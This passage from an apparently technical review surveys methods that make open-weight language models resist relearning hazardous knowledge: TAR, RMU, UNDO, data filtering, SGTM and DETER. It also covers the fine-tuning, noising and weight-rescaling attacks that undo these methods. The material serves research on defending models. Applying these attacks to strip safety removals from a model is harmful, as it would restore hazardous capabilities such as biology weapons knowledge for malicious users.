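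TAR and MUDMAN both used few updates, but for different reasons. Tamirisa and colleagues found that longer simulated attacks made TAR more resistant, but they stopped at 64 steps to keep the running time reasonable. Sondej and colleagues kept MUDMAN's trials short because they needed many of them to find good settings. They ran 300 trials on WMDP-Bio in about 20 hours on one GPU, an average of four minutes each, including the relearning attack. A developer who already had the settings could train a model of that size, about a billion parameters, for 100 times as long in less than seven hours.

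The need to preserve other abilities limits how much damage a defence may do, but not how many updates it makes. In the WMDP-Bio trials, Sondej and colleagues paused unlearning when the loss on retain text had risen by 0.05 and abandoned the trial if it rose by 0.1. A developer could stay within such a limit by making more updates, each of them smaller. But the extra updates help only if they still change the parts of the model that hold the knowledge, and they would not if unlearning had already made those parts dormant.

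Suitable forget text may be harder to get than computing time. TAR's biology forget sets contain 61,816 passages, and the simulated attackers go through them many times. For some of their test attacks, Tamirisa and colleagues used a separate biology corpus of 598,933 passages of similar length, but they could not find an equally good one for chemistry or cybersecurity. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP datasets and tests together cost more than $200,000 to make. A shortage of text would also affect attackers, but they may need only a few examples, whereas a defence has to cover the whole subject.

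A small training budget may limit the changes to familiar text and attacks. Unlearning carries over quite well to new text. RMU trains on biology papers, yet it also lowers accuracy on multiple-choice questions it wasn't trained on. Resistance to fine-tuning carries over less reliably. TAR's simulated attackers all changed every weight, and both LoRA attacks in its first evaluation succeeded. RepNoise failed against a small set of harmful questions from a different source. The narrow range of attacks therefore seems to be a bigger problem than the narrow range of text.

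Qian and colleagues' idea of a shared inhibitor would explain this difference without involving the budget. One inhibitor for the whole subject would also suppress answers to unseen questions, but a few examples would be enough to switch it off. If so, training for longer might only strengthen the same inhibitor.

Anyone who holds the weights can choose the text, settings and length of the attack, but attackers often don't need more steps than the defender. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes tests of five unlearning methods, including RMU, on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary instructions restored the forgotten knowledge in most of the unlearned models. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking.

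These results fit the idea that the defence made a shallow change, but they don't show whether the cause was short training, as the budget argument holds, or the wrong method. Even equal budgets would favour the attacker, who needs only one successful attack, while the defence must withstand all of them.

### Pruning as a test of the argument

The argument fits pruning poorly. Pochinkov and Schoots prune neurons without any training, so a developer can't strengthen the method by training for longer. The method does need text to score the neurons, but adding more soon hardly changes the ranking. The scores are averages, and each halving of their random error takes four times as much text. Even with a perfect ranking, the model could still relearn the material with its remaining weights.

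Choosing more precisely what to delete may help more than extra data. Sondej and colleagues first tried deleting the neurons that were most active on forget text and least active on retain text. They then tried deleting individual weights, scoring each weight by the activation entering it multiplied by the activation leaving it. This worked much better than deleting neurons, but training with gradients located the knowledge even better.

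A developer could use a larger training budget by repeating the pruning. After each round, the developer would fine-tune a copy of the pruned model on the forget text, find the weights that had taken over the role of the deleted ones, and delete those from the pruned model too. This would be a form of training under tampering, and the compute it needed would depend on the number of rounds.

### What simulating a long attack would cost

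The budget argument is most persuasive for methods that simulate an attack at every outer step. With N outer steps, attacks of K steps and a safety gradient after every s attack steps, the number of gradient computations on the copies is

$$C = NK\left(1 + \frac{1}{s}\right).$$

For TAR, N is 750, K is 64 and s is about 4, so C is 60,000. Now suppose a developer wants to train against the 10,000-step attack that O'Brien and colleagues used, and runs 1,000 outer steps. The attacker's updates alone take

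$$1{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

gradient computations, and the safety gradients add another 2.5 million. Simulating the attack 1,000 times would mean processing 305 billion tokens, more than half as many as in the whole pretraining run. On the two GPUs that ran the original attack in 17 hours, it would take nearly two years. A defence on this scale would no longer have a small budget.

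Developers may not need to simulate the whole attack. TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, but in the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR withstood nearly all of their test attacks. Most of those ran for 1,000 steps, about 16 times as long as the simulated ones. If the same ratio held for longer attacks, a developer could prepare for 10,000 steps by simulating 640. With 1,000 outer steps, that would still take 640,000 attack steps and about 20 billion tokens, or 3.5% of the pretraining run. These figures would roughly double if the calculation used the corrected version of the paper, in which TAR resisted attacks consistently for 500 steps. There is no particular reason to expect either ratio to hold for 10,000-step attacks.

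MUDMAN saves compute in another way, by continuing to train the same copy while the main model changes. Training one copy for 10,000 steps would then take 10,000 attack steps instead of ten million. But the copy gradually becomes out of date, and each replacement has to relearn from the beginning.

When Sondej and colleagues split a fixed amount of compute among several simulated LoRA attackers, the results were no better than with one. They suspect that each attacker repeated much of the same learning. These attackers were all of one kind, so mixing different kinds of attack might still help.

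Latent adversarial training avoids most of the extra computation. O'Brien and colleagues used only four steps of simulated attack for each training step. Fine-tuning still broke the resulting models much sooner than models pretrained on filtered data, so reducing the computation may make the simulated attack less realistic.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

Some unlearning methods had small training budgets and failed, but this does not show that the budgets caused the failures. The versions of RMU, RepNoise and circuit breaking that outsiders have tested fit this pattern. For TAR, it depends on whether "small" means small compared with pretraining, and MUDMAN has had no comparable independent test. The failed methods also share other features that could explain the failures. For example, they all start from a model that already has the knowledge, and most of them change its activations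 or outputs without checking what remains in the weights.

The strong claim is that no method with a small budget can succeed. Let 𝒟<sub>B</sub> be the set of all defences that use a budget of at most B and keep general ability above an agreed level. If θ<sub>d</sub> are the weights that defence d produces, and τ is the recovery time defined earlier, the strong claim is that

$$\max_{d \in \mathcal{D}_B} \; \min_{A} \; \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta_d; A) \le T,$$

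where T is a number of steps that an attacker can easily afford. A successful attack says nothing about defences that nobody has tried, so a long list of failures cannot establish the strong claim. That would need a proof covering every defence within the budget, or at least a mechanism that would defeat all of them.

Recovery time under a fixed attack depends on more than the training budget. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of a model's weights without changing its output, and the median time to reach 60% accuracy on the attacker's training questions rose from 125 steps to 225. The rescaling needed no training or data. It isn't a real defence, because an attacker could reverse it.

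Developers also partly choose this budget. O'Brien and colleagues spent less than 1% of their training compute on filtering. For a model trained on 550 billion tokens, spending 1% on a post-training defence would allow 5.5 billion tokens, about seven times as many as TAR's simulated attackers process. A company that can afford to pretrain a model can afford this too. Finding enough data would be harder, since the WMDP biology forget set has only about 153 million tokens and the defence would have to go through it about 36 times.

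Post-training may be limited by starting too late rather than by its small budget. *DETER* provides some evidence for this by comparing two methods that used the same number of medical tokens. RMU, applied after pretraining, raised the number of fine-tuning tokens an attacker needed to 1.3 to 1.5 times the number needed after filtering alone. Gradient ascent during pretraining raised it to 3 to 20 times. The amount of medical text cannot explain this gap, but timing may not fully explain it either, because the two methods also used different objectives.

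Casper and colleagues think that running these algorithms for a long time, or during pretraining, might make models more resistant. They also think there may be fundamental limits on how deeply post-training can remove some kinds of knowledge. As a developer gives the same method more steps and more text, recovery time should keep rising if the small budget is the problem, but level off if the problem is post-training itself.

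## What more data and earlier intervention achieve

Researchers have tried giving defences far more text, rebuilding a model's weights and intervening during pretraining, mostly with small models. Their results help to show whether defences fail because they use too little text or because they start too late.

### Matching a model that never learned the subject

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began with an ideal case. They pretrained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove. They also pretrained an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the first model directly to behave exactly like the oracle, since an unlearning method can hardly do better than that.

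Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. At each position in the text, the student minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\Vert\, p_S) = \sum_i p_T(i) \log \frac{p_T(i)}{p_S(i)},$$

where p<sub>T</sub>(i) and p<sub>S</sub>(i) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token i. The sum is zero when the two agree on every token. Lee and colleagues ran this training over the English and Korean pretraining text until the loss was close to zero. They then fine-tuned the student on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens, at ten different learning rates.

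The student relearned Korean much faster than the oracle. A second student, trained from random weights with the same teacher and text, relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. The pattern was the same in a 300-million-parameter model that had to lose multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

This result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the budget argument. The matching made a full pass through the pretraining corpus, so the defence budget was as large as the pretraining budget, yet the knowledge still came back quickly. The starting weights made the difference, probably because the gradient is almost zero once the student's outputs match the teacher's, so further training barely changes the weights, whatever knowledge they still hold. The experiment covers only training on outputs, though, and a method that acts on the weights more directly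 might make better use of a large budget.

### Damaging the weights and repairing them

Developers don't normally have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues tried ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They trained the teachers to unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division, using gradient ascent plus a retain term, RMU, or a method that maximises entropy on forget text. Then they distilled each teacher into a student that started with random weights. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some did nearly as well as the oracle. A student learns only from its teacher's outputs, which no longer reveal the knowledge the teacher still contains.

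A teacher that unlearns poorly produces a worse student. In the arithmetic test, the teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the problems it should have retained and 6.8% on those it should have forgotten, while the teacher unlearned with maximum entropy had 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant.

Starting from random weights means paying for pretraining again. To reduce the bill, Lee and colleagues only partly destroy the old weights, in a procedure they call UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs):

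1. Unlearn the subject with an ordinary method. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage every weight in the copy.
3. Train the damaged copy on the teacher's outputs until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retain text, or until it has gone through the whole pretraining corpus once.

The damage follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

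where N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β scales the noise. When both are 1, nothing remains of the old model. Lee and colleagues usually set β to 0.1. With α at 0.6, a weight of 0.5 that draws a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and shrinking alone (β = 0) can also work.

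They scored resistance on a scale where 0 is the teacher's own resistance and 1 is that of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

P is performance on the forgotten subject after the attack. As α increased, resistance for Korean rose roughly in proportion to the compute spent on repair, but arithmetic showed little benefit until α reached about 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires classifying every document.

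UNDO's results were less impressive when Lee and colleagues moved to WMDP and Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google. Google had trained the model on two trillion tokens, but Lee and colleagues were limited to 300 million for the repair, or 0.015% as many. The table shows general accuracy after the repair.

| Share of the weights discarded (α) | MMLU after repair |
|---:|---:|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
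| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The repaired model performed at chance level with the setting at 0.6, which had worked well on the small models. Recovering from that much damage had taken about 35% of the small models' pretraining corpus in the language test and about 20% in the arithmetic test. Lee and colleagues therefore used 0.25. This made both RMU and the entropy method more resistant to relearning on WMDP, but other defences offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability.

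They blame too little training, which is plausible given the table. The budget limits this method because it determines how much damage a developer can repair. But more data does not necessarily improve other defences. The student that matched the oracle had plenty of data but kept its old weights, and it gained very little resistance from that data.

In the attacks on Gemma, RepNoise withstood some kinds of fine-tuning better than others, and it did much worse when the attacker first applied the damage formula to the released weights with α = 0.05. An attacker can do this in moments, but tests seldom include it.

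### Filtering the text before pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem of old weights by keeping the subject out of the training data, using either a strong or a weak filter. The strong filter used only the keyword search described earlier. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the final 50 billion a small classifier checked the flagged documents and let almost half of them back in. Both kinds of model trained on the full 550 billion tokens, so they repeated a small part of the remaining text.

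Before any attack, the filtered models were no better than ones protected by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions a little further, while filtering did better when the model could not see the answer options together. Neither method changed general ability much.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the models with circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not improve their knowledge of hazardous biology at all. O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model four times, twice by changing all the weights and twice with LoRA, always at a learning rate of 0.00002. These attacks were long but covered few settings, and others might have succeeded sooner. Rosati and colleagues have since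 challenged the idea that missing information alone explains such resistance.

The resistance of filtered models is hard to reconcile with the view that resistance depends on how long a developer trains against the unwanted text, because these models were never trained against it. Filtering took little compute, but it requires control over pretraining, so applying it to an existing model means pretraining that model again.

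To add an active defence to filtering, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP biology papers with false information, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and mixed the altered papers into the final stage of pretraining. These papers seemed to slow relearning slightly, but the researchers found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The models' scores on hazardous biology often rose, and the researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. Even in pretraining, an intervention's success depends on the choice of text and objective.

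Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, which were easy to answer with the abstract but hard for a non-expert without it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this and made the filtered models more resistant to prompts with worked examples. But when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract, every combination of defences failed. Someone who already has the right paper may not need much help from a model of this size, but a more capable model could do more with the same paper.

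How well filtering works also seems to depend on what the developer wants to remove. Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that filtering can build lasting safeguards when it covers a whole scientific or technical field. Results have been poor for narrower scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxicity. One attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was also ineffective, but so few details have been published that it is hard to tell whether the idea or its execution was at fault.

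### Confining the knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filtering depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier O'Brien and colleagues built finds 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Loosening the filter keeps more useful science but lets more hazardous text through.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and others proposed in 2024, keeps the unwanted documents in the corpus but controls which weights learn from them. The developer reserves a small part of the network for updates from those documents and deletes that part after training. With pruning, the developer has to look for knowledge that ordinary pretraining has already spread through the model.

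Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking). It sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently:

| Label on the text | Weights that process it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | All | Reserved weights only |
| Retain | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Uncertain | All | All |

For forget text, the training program computes the gradient for the whole model and then sets it to zero everywhere outside the reserved part. For retain text, it switches off the reserved part, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

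The original version of gradient routing blocked the error signal as it passed back through the activations. This also altered the updates to other weights, and forget text could still change some weights outside the reserved part. Masking the weight gradients avoids both problems.

The method has an advantage over filtering in handling the uncertain group. To test this, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons for Spanish. They then left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With filtering, the model learned a good deal of Spanish from just a few missed stories. SGTM lost its effect much more slowly, because the unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the reserved weights, which had already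 specialised in Spanish. Leakage into other weights shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though these are all tiny models. SGTM left the model's English slightly worse than filtering did.

In a more realistic test, they trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. One filter dropped only the biology articles, and a stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM gave a better balance than either, with less biology left at any given level of general performance. It needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on biology and counted the tokens it took to reach the biology loss of the baseline model:

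| Method | Fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---:|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering, biology articles only | 85 million |
| Filtering, with related subjects | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM thus resisted about as well as the stricter filter, even though the model had trained on all the biology articles. A model can apparently learn a subject during pretraining and still be slow to relearn it if the developer confines the knowledge to certain weights as it forms and then sets those weights to zero. An attacker can train the zeroed weights again, as with any pruned model, but the remaining network has had little chance to store the subject.

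### Gradient ascent during pretraining

Filtering and SGTM leave the model without the knowledge, but they don't push it away from the subject. *DETER*, by Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi, tests whether pushing it away helps. They tried to remove medicine, which small models can learn well enough to measure, while keeping the closely related subject of biology.

They first used a classifier to rank the pretraining documents by how medical they were, then removed the most medical ones until 20% of the tokens were gone. The most medical quarter of the removed text became the forget set. They pretrained on the remaining text and took one step of gradient ascent on the forget set every 50 steps, usually at five times the ordinary learning rate. If the batches are the same size, this adds about 2% to the compute.

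The two kinds of step change the same weights, but each has its own optimiser state, the running averages of past gradients that the optimiser uses to set the next update. Sharing these averages made the forgetting look far stronger. In a test on a model with 113 million parameters, loss on medical text was 10.99 above that of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.47 when the averages were separate. But sharing did much more damage to the model's performance on biology, and fine-tuning undid the forgetting almost as quickly in both versions, so a high loss on forget text at release again did not predict resistance.

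Glarou and Jaggi also compared their method with token filtering, a finer filter that Rathi and Radford proposed in 2026. It leaves a document in the corpus but replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder and doesn't train the model to predict them. This can remove a medical passage from an otherwise harmless article, but it requires running a second model over every token. The table shows how many tokens of PubMed text (medical research papers) each model had to be trained on before its loss on other PubMed text fell to that of an unfiltered model. The attacker could tune the learning rate.

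| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

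In the largest model, DETER lasted nearly 14 times as long as RMU and did less general damage. Its loss on retained text was 0.01 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.06 for RMU, and it also kept more biology knowledge. The steep rise with model size is harder to interpret, because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and heavier token filtering for the largest model to keep general performance comparable.

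### What the match with RMU controls

The amount of medical text can't explain the gap, because both methods processed the same number of forget-set tokens. Both also built on document filtering, and Glarou and Jaggi searched for the RMU settings that best resisted fine-tuning without damaging the model's general abilities too much.

RMU also received far more forget text than post-training defences usually do. The largest model trained on about 20.6 billion tokens. DETER took one suppression step for every 50 ordinary ones, so, assuming equal batches, it used about 410 million tokens of medical text, or 2% of the pretraining total. RMU used the same amount but lasted only about one and a half times as long as filtering alone. For this method at least, much more forget text did not produce much resistance.

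RMU and DETER still have different objectives, and RMU changes only three layers while DETER can change any weight. To check how much the objective matters, Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same medical documents. The resulting unlearning lasted only 1.04 to 1.06 times as long as filtering, compared with 13.5 times when the gradient ascent took place during pretraining. The objective alone therefore doesn't explain DETER's advantage.

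The comparison can't separate the two remaining explanations. One is that DETER acts earlier, while the model is still forming its representations. The other is that it follows each step of suppression with 50 steps of ordinary training, in which the model can rebuild useful abilities around the damage. Methods applied after pretraining instead rely on a penalty for changing predictions on retained text, which can only keep the model close to its current state.

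Experiments with a later start favour the second explanation. Glarou and Jaggi compared suppression throughout pretraining with suppression over only the last 40% of it. The later start used a suppression step every 20 training steps instead of every 50, so both runs had the same number. They also adjusted the strength of suppression so that general loss was similar. The figures are multiples of the resistance that document filtering gave.

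| Model size | Suppression from the start | Suppression from 60% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 113 million | 3.05 | 3.67 |
| 224 million | 4.07 | 6.78 |
| 521 million | 13.53 | 16.01 |

The late start gave more resistance at every size. Closer spacing does not explain this, because the smallest model reached only 2.77 with a suppression step every 20 steps from the beginning. In the 521-million-parameter model, the early start did less damage to related knowledge, raising loss on biology questions by 0.70, compared with 1.02 for the late start. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model early in training has not yet separated medicine from neighbouring subjects, so suppression at that stage damages features the subjects share, and that larger models get past this stage sooner.

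If suppression works well after 60% of pretraining, it might also work after 100%, as long as the developer resumed ordinary training alongside it. For the 521-million-parameter model, the last 40% of pretraining was about 4.2 billion tokens, so an equally long run after pretraining would be post-training with a very large budget. This experiment would test the budget argument more directly than any of those above. Suppression might work less well on an existing open-weight model, because such a model would normally have learned the subject from unfiltered text. In the smallest model, suppression without filtering did slow relearning, but the model lost more general ability for the same resistance than it did with filtering.

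### How much the attacks on DETER recovered

Every model in these tests reached the unfiltered model's PubMed loss. The largest DETER model took 51 fine-tuning steps, or 2.09 million tokens, about 0.010% of the tokens used to pretrain it. Filtering alone lasted fewer than three steps. The tests covered only one harmless subject, models of at most 1.03 billion parameters, one pretraining run per configuration and attacks that fine-tuned on PubMed. Resistance could be quite different for hazardous knowledge in a model 100 times as large.

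Three steps is a surprisingly poor result for filtering, given that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about the subject. Glarou and Jaggi counted the steps until the filtered model predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one, and a model can get better at that by picking up the style and common vocabulary of research papers.

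Their results on medical questions support this. For each 521-million-parameter model, they measured how much higher its loss on the correct answers was than the unfiltered model's, both before the attack and when its PubMed loss had fully recovered.

| Method | Before the attack | When PubMed loss had recovered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
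| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

None of the models had regained the unfiltered model's ability to answer, and the filtered one had become slightly worse at answering. RMU lost most of its effect within 160,000 tokens. DETER and token filtering ended at the same level on this measure, but DETER took almost nine times as much fine-tuning to reach it. In a longer attack on the two largest model sizes, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering on medical questions to the end, but token filtering caught up with DETER. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining the two but have not yet tried it.

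## Whether removing information is enough to slow relearning

Showing that a model holds no information about a subject cannot guarantee that it will relearn the subject slowly, as Rosati and colleagues prove in their October 2026 paper on certifying tamper resistance. The models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on filtered text did resist fine-tuning much longer than models that had learned the subject and then unlearned it. This could be because the filtered models had no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring back, but Rosati and colleagues argue that the advantage may come from how the filtered models' weights happen to be scaled.

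### What a guarantee would have to state

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces your uncertainty about another. For an answer Y and something you can inspect, Z, such as a model's weights or activations, it is

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z),$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand and H(Y | Z) is what remains once you know Z. An answer that is equally likely to be yes or no has one bit of uncertainty. If Z always gives the answer away, the mutual information is one bit. If Z only lets you guess right three times out of four, about 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 0.19 bits.

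Perfect filtering leaves zero mutual information between a model's weights and the harmful documents, since the model never trains on them. Perfect unlearning would instead leave zero mutual information between the model's internal representation and the right answer, so even the best possible probe could only guess.

A guarantee of tamper resistance, or certificate, has to turn a measurement like this into a minimum recovery time. Let γ(θ) be the measurement on the released weights and 𝒜 a named class of attacks. The certificate is a bound B with

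$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \;\le\; \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A)$$

for every model it covers. For example, a developer might promise that any model with zero information about a subject will withstand at least 1,000 steps of full fine-tuning, whatever the learning rate. A promise of one step would be worthless, because any attack on a model that doesn't already meet the target needs at least one.

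The class of attacks has to cover different optimisers too. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained the models in *DETER* with the Muon optimiser, and an attacker who used AdamW was slower than one who used Muon. They attacked each model with the optimiser that had pretrained it, because a guarantee that covered only AdamW would have looked stronger than it was.

B depends only on the measurement, so it has to hold for every model with the same measurement, including the one that recovers fastest. A single model that has zero information but recovers quickly is enough to rule out a useful guarantee.

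### The same function at different speeds

Two sets of weights can compute the same function but learn at different speeds. For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, and output abx, where x is 1 or −1. Multiplying a by a nonzero number and dividing b by the same number does not change the output. This rescaling is reversible, so it cannot add or remove information.

Suppose an attacker wants the output to equal x, which means raising ab to 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradients are

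$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (ab-1)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (ab-1)\,a.$$

In each row below, *a* starts at zero, so the model outputs zero for every input and has no information about the answer. The learning rate is 0.1.

| Starting weights (a, b) | ab after one step | Steps until ab reaches 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| (0, 0.5) | 0.025 | 24 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 15 |
| (0, 2) | 0.4 | 5 |
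| (0, 3) | 0.9 | 1 |

These four models are indistinguishable by their outputs, but one takes 24 times as long to recover as another. An attacker with the slowest model could rescale it into the fastest, or raise the learning rate to 3.6, which would bring ab to 0.9 in one step.

Conversely, a model can retain information that its outputs barely show. Suppose a one-weight model starts at zero, takes a step of 0.1 towards a harmful label of 1 or −1, and then trains on 20 harmless examples with label zero, each of which shrinks the weight by a tenth. The output ends up at only 0.012 or −0.012, so the model seems to have forgotten the label, but the sign of the weight still holds the full bit of information about which label it was.

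### Zero information and recovery in one step

The proof uses a single weight set to zero, like the earlier illustration of activation noising, but here one step fully restores the right answer. The input X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the right answer Y equals X, and the model's output is aX with a = 0, so the mutual information is zero. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1 and reduces the loss to zero.

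The construction also covers filtering. Rosati and colleagues add a separate weight for harmless tasks and train only that weight, using safe data. The harmful data therefore has no influence on the released weights, but the attack still succeeds in one step without affecting the harmless task. So when either kind of information is zero, a certificate based on it can guarantee only that an attack needs at least one step.

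Zero information does not imply fast recovery either. In the two-weight model, starting at (0, 0) also gives an output of zero, but both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. Recovery speed depends on how the output responds to small changes in the weights, which the amount of information does not determine.

Letting the input reveal the answer is similar to what happens in a pretrained network, where earlier layers supply features that make a new task easy. Rosati and colleagues added a small trainable component to the language model Pythia-160M, whose own weights they kept fixed, and set the component's output to zero for every input. They then trained it to sort news articles into four categories. In the typical run, accuracy reached at least 70% after one training step. When they scaled the features down to 2% of their original size, this took about 306 steps,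 and at 1.5%, 500 steps were not enough. They used the same learning rate throughout, and raising it would have removed the difference entirely.

The proof concerns how fast a model learns from text the attacker supplies, so it does not weaken the protection of facts the attacker lacks. In Deeb and Roger's example, if neither the weights nor the attacker's text contains information about when the World Health Organization was founded, no amount of fine-tuning can recover the date. Removing information can still protect isolated facts like this, but it cannot guarantee that an attacker with a textbook will need a long time to teach the model.

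### Rescaling the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues then tested the argument on O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model and the one with the strong filter. In a transformer, each attention head compares tokens by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. Multiplying every query by eight and dividing every key by eight keeps these products, and therefore the model's outputs, the same. The rescaling takes a single pass over the weights.

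Under plain gradient descent, rescaling has the same effect as giving the queries and keys different learning rates. If α is the factor for the query weights and η the learning rate, the attack on the rescaled model is equivalent to an attack on the original with rates of

$$\eta_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{\alpha^2}, \qquad \eta_{\text{key}} = \alpha^2 \eta.$$

With α = 8, the query weights learn 64 times more slowly and the key weights 64 times faster.

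The attack trained all the weights on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions, with 100 others held out for testing. It made one pass of 293 steps, with four questions per batch. Rosati and colleagues checked accuracy every 25 steps. The table gives averages over three runs with the questions in different orders, except in the last column, which gives the median.

| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to 60% on training questions |
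|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, rescaling was enough for the filtered model to catch up with the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the biology text.

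### How far the challenge to filtering goes

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" after accounting for scaling. Elsewhere they limit the claim to these runs and this training budget, and this narrower claim fits the evidence better.

The comparison is incomplete by the researchers' own standard. They argue that a guarantee has to hold for the fastest version of a model that an attacker can easily reach, but they looked for a faster version only of the filtered model. They never ran the unfiltered model with α = 8, which might have sped it up too. The slowed version of the unfiltered model shows that rankings can reverse, but an attacker would have no reason to choose it.

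A six-point gap also remains in the held-out results between the rescaled filtered model and the ordinary unfiltered one. With 100 questions, the sampling error on each score is about five points, so the gap could be larger or due to chance. The scores are also hard to interpret because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test. The unscaled filtered model's 45.3% may therefore reflect little knowledge of biology.

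O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack ran for about 34 times as many steps as the shorter test and used text on the subject rather than test questions. A rescaling that saves 25 steps out of 150 may not save thousands out of 10,000. The shorter test also used only one learning rate, and a higher one might have helped the unscaled filtered model as much as rescaling did.

Another comparison, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026), does vary the learning rate. It measured how many fine-tuning steps several models took to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio. All the models except the filtered one were versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The entries are averages over three runs, and "over 510" means that the model was still below 60% when the attack ended.

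| Model | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No unlearning | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| Circuit breaking | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| TAR | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| NPO with SAM | over 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| Filtered pretraining | not reported | not reported | over 510 | 126 |

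Most of these defences would have looked strong if tested only at the lowest learning rate, but none of the post-training methods lasted beyond 66 steps at the highest. The filtered model lasted about twice as long as the best of them at that rate, and much longer at 0.00001. However, it is a different model, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. With larger batches, it also reached 60% in about 200 steps at 0.00001. Filtering probably does give some resistance, but far less against these attacks than the original figure of 10,000 steps suggests.

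O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. To settle the dispute, someone would need to search over scalings and learning rates for both models, then run the best attacks on biology text for as long as the original attacks ran.

### Consequences for the four families

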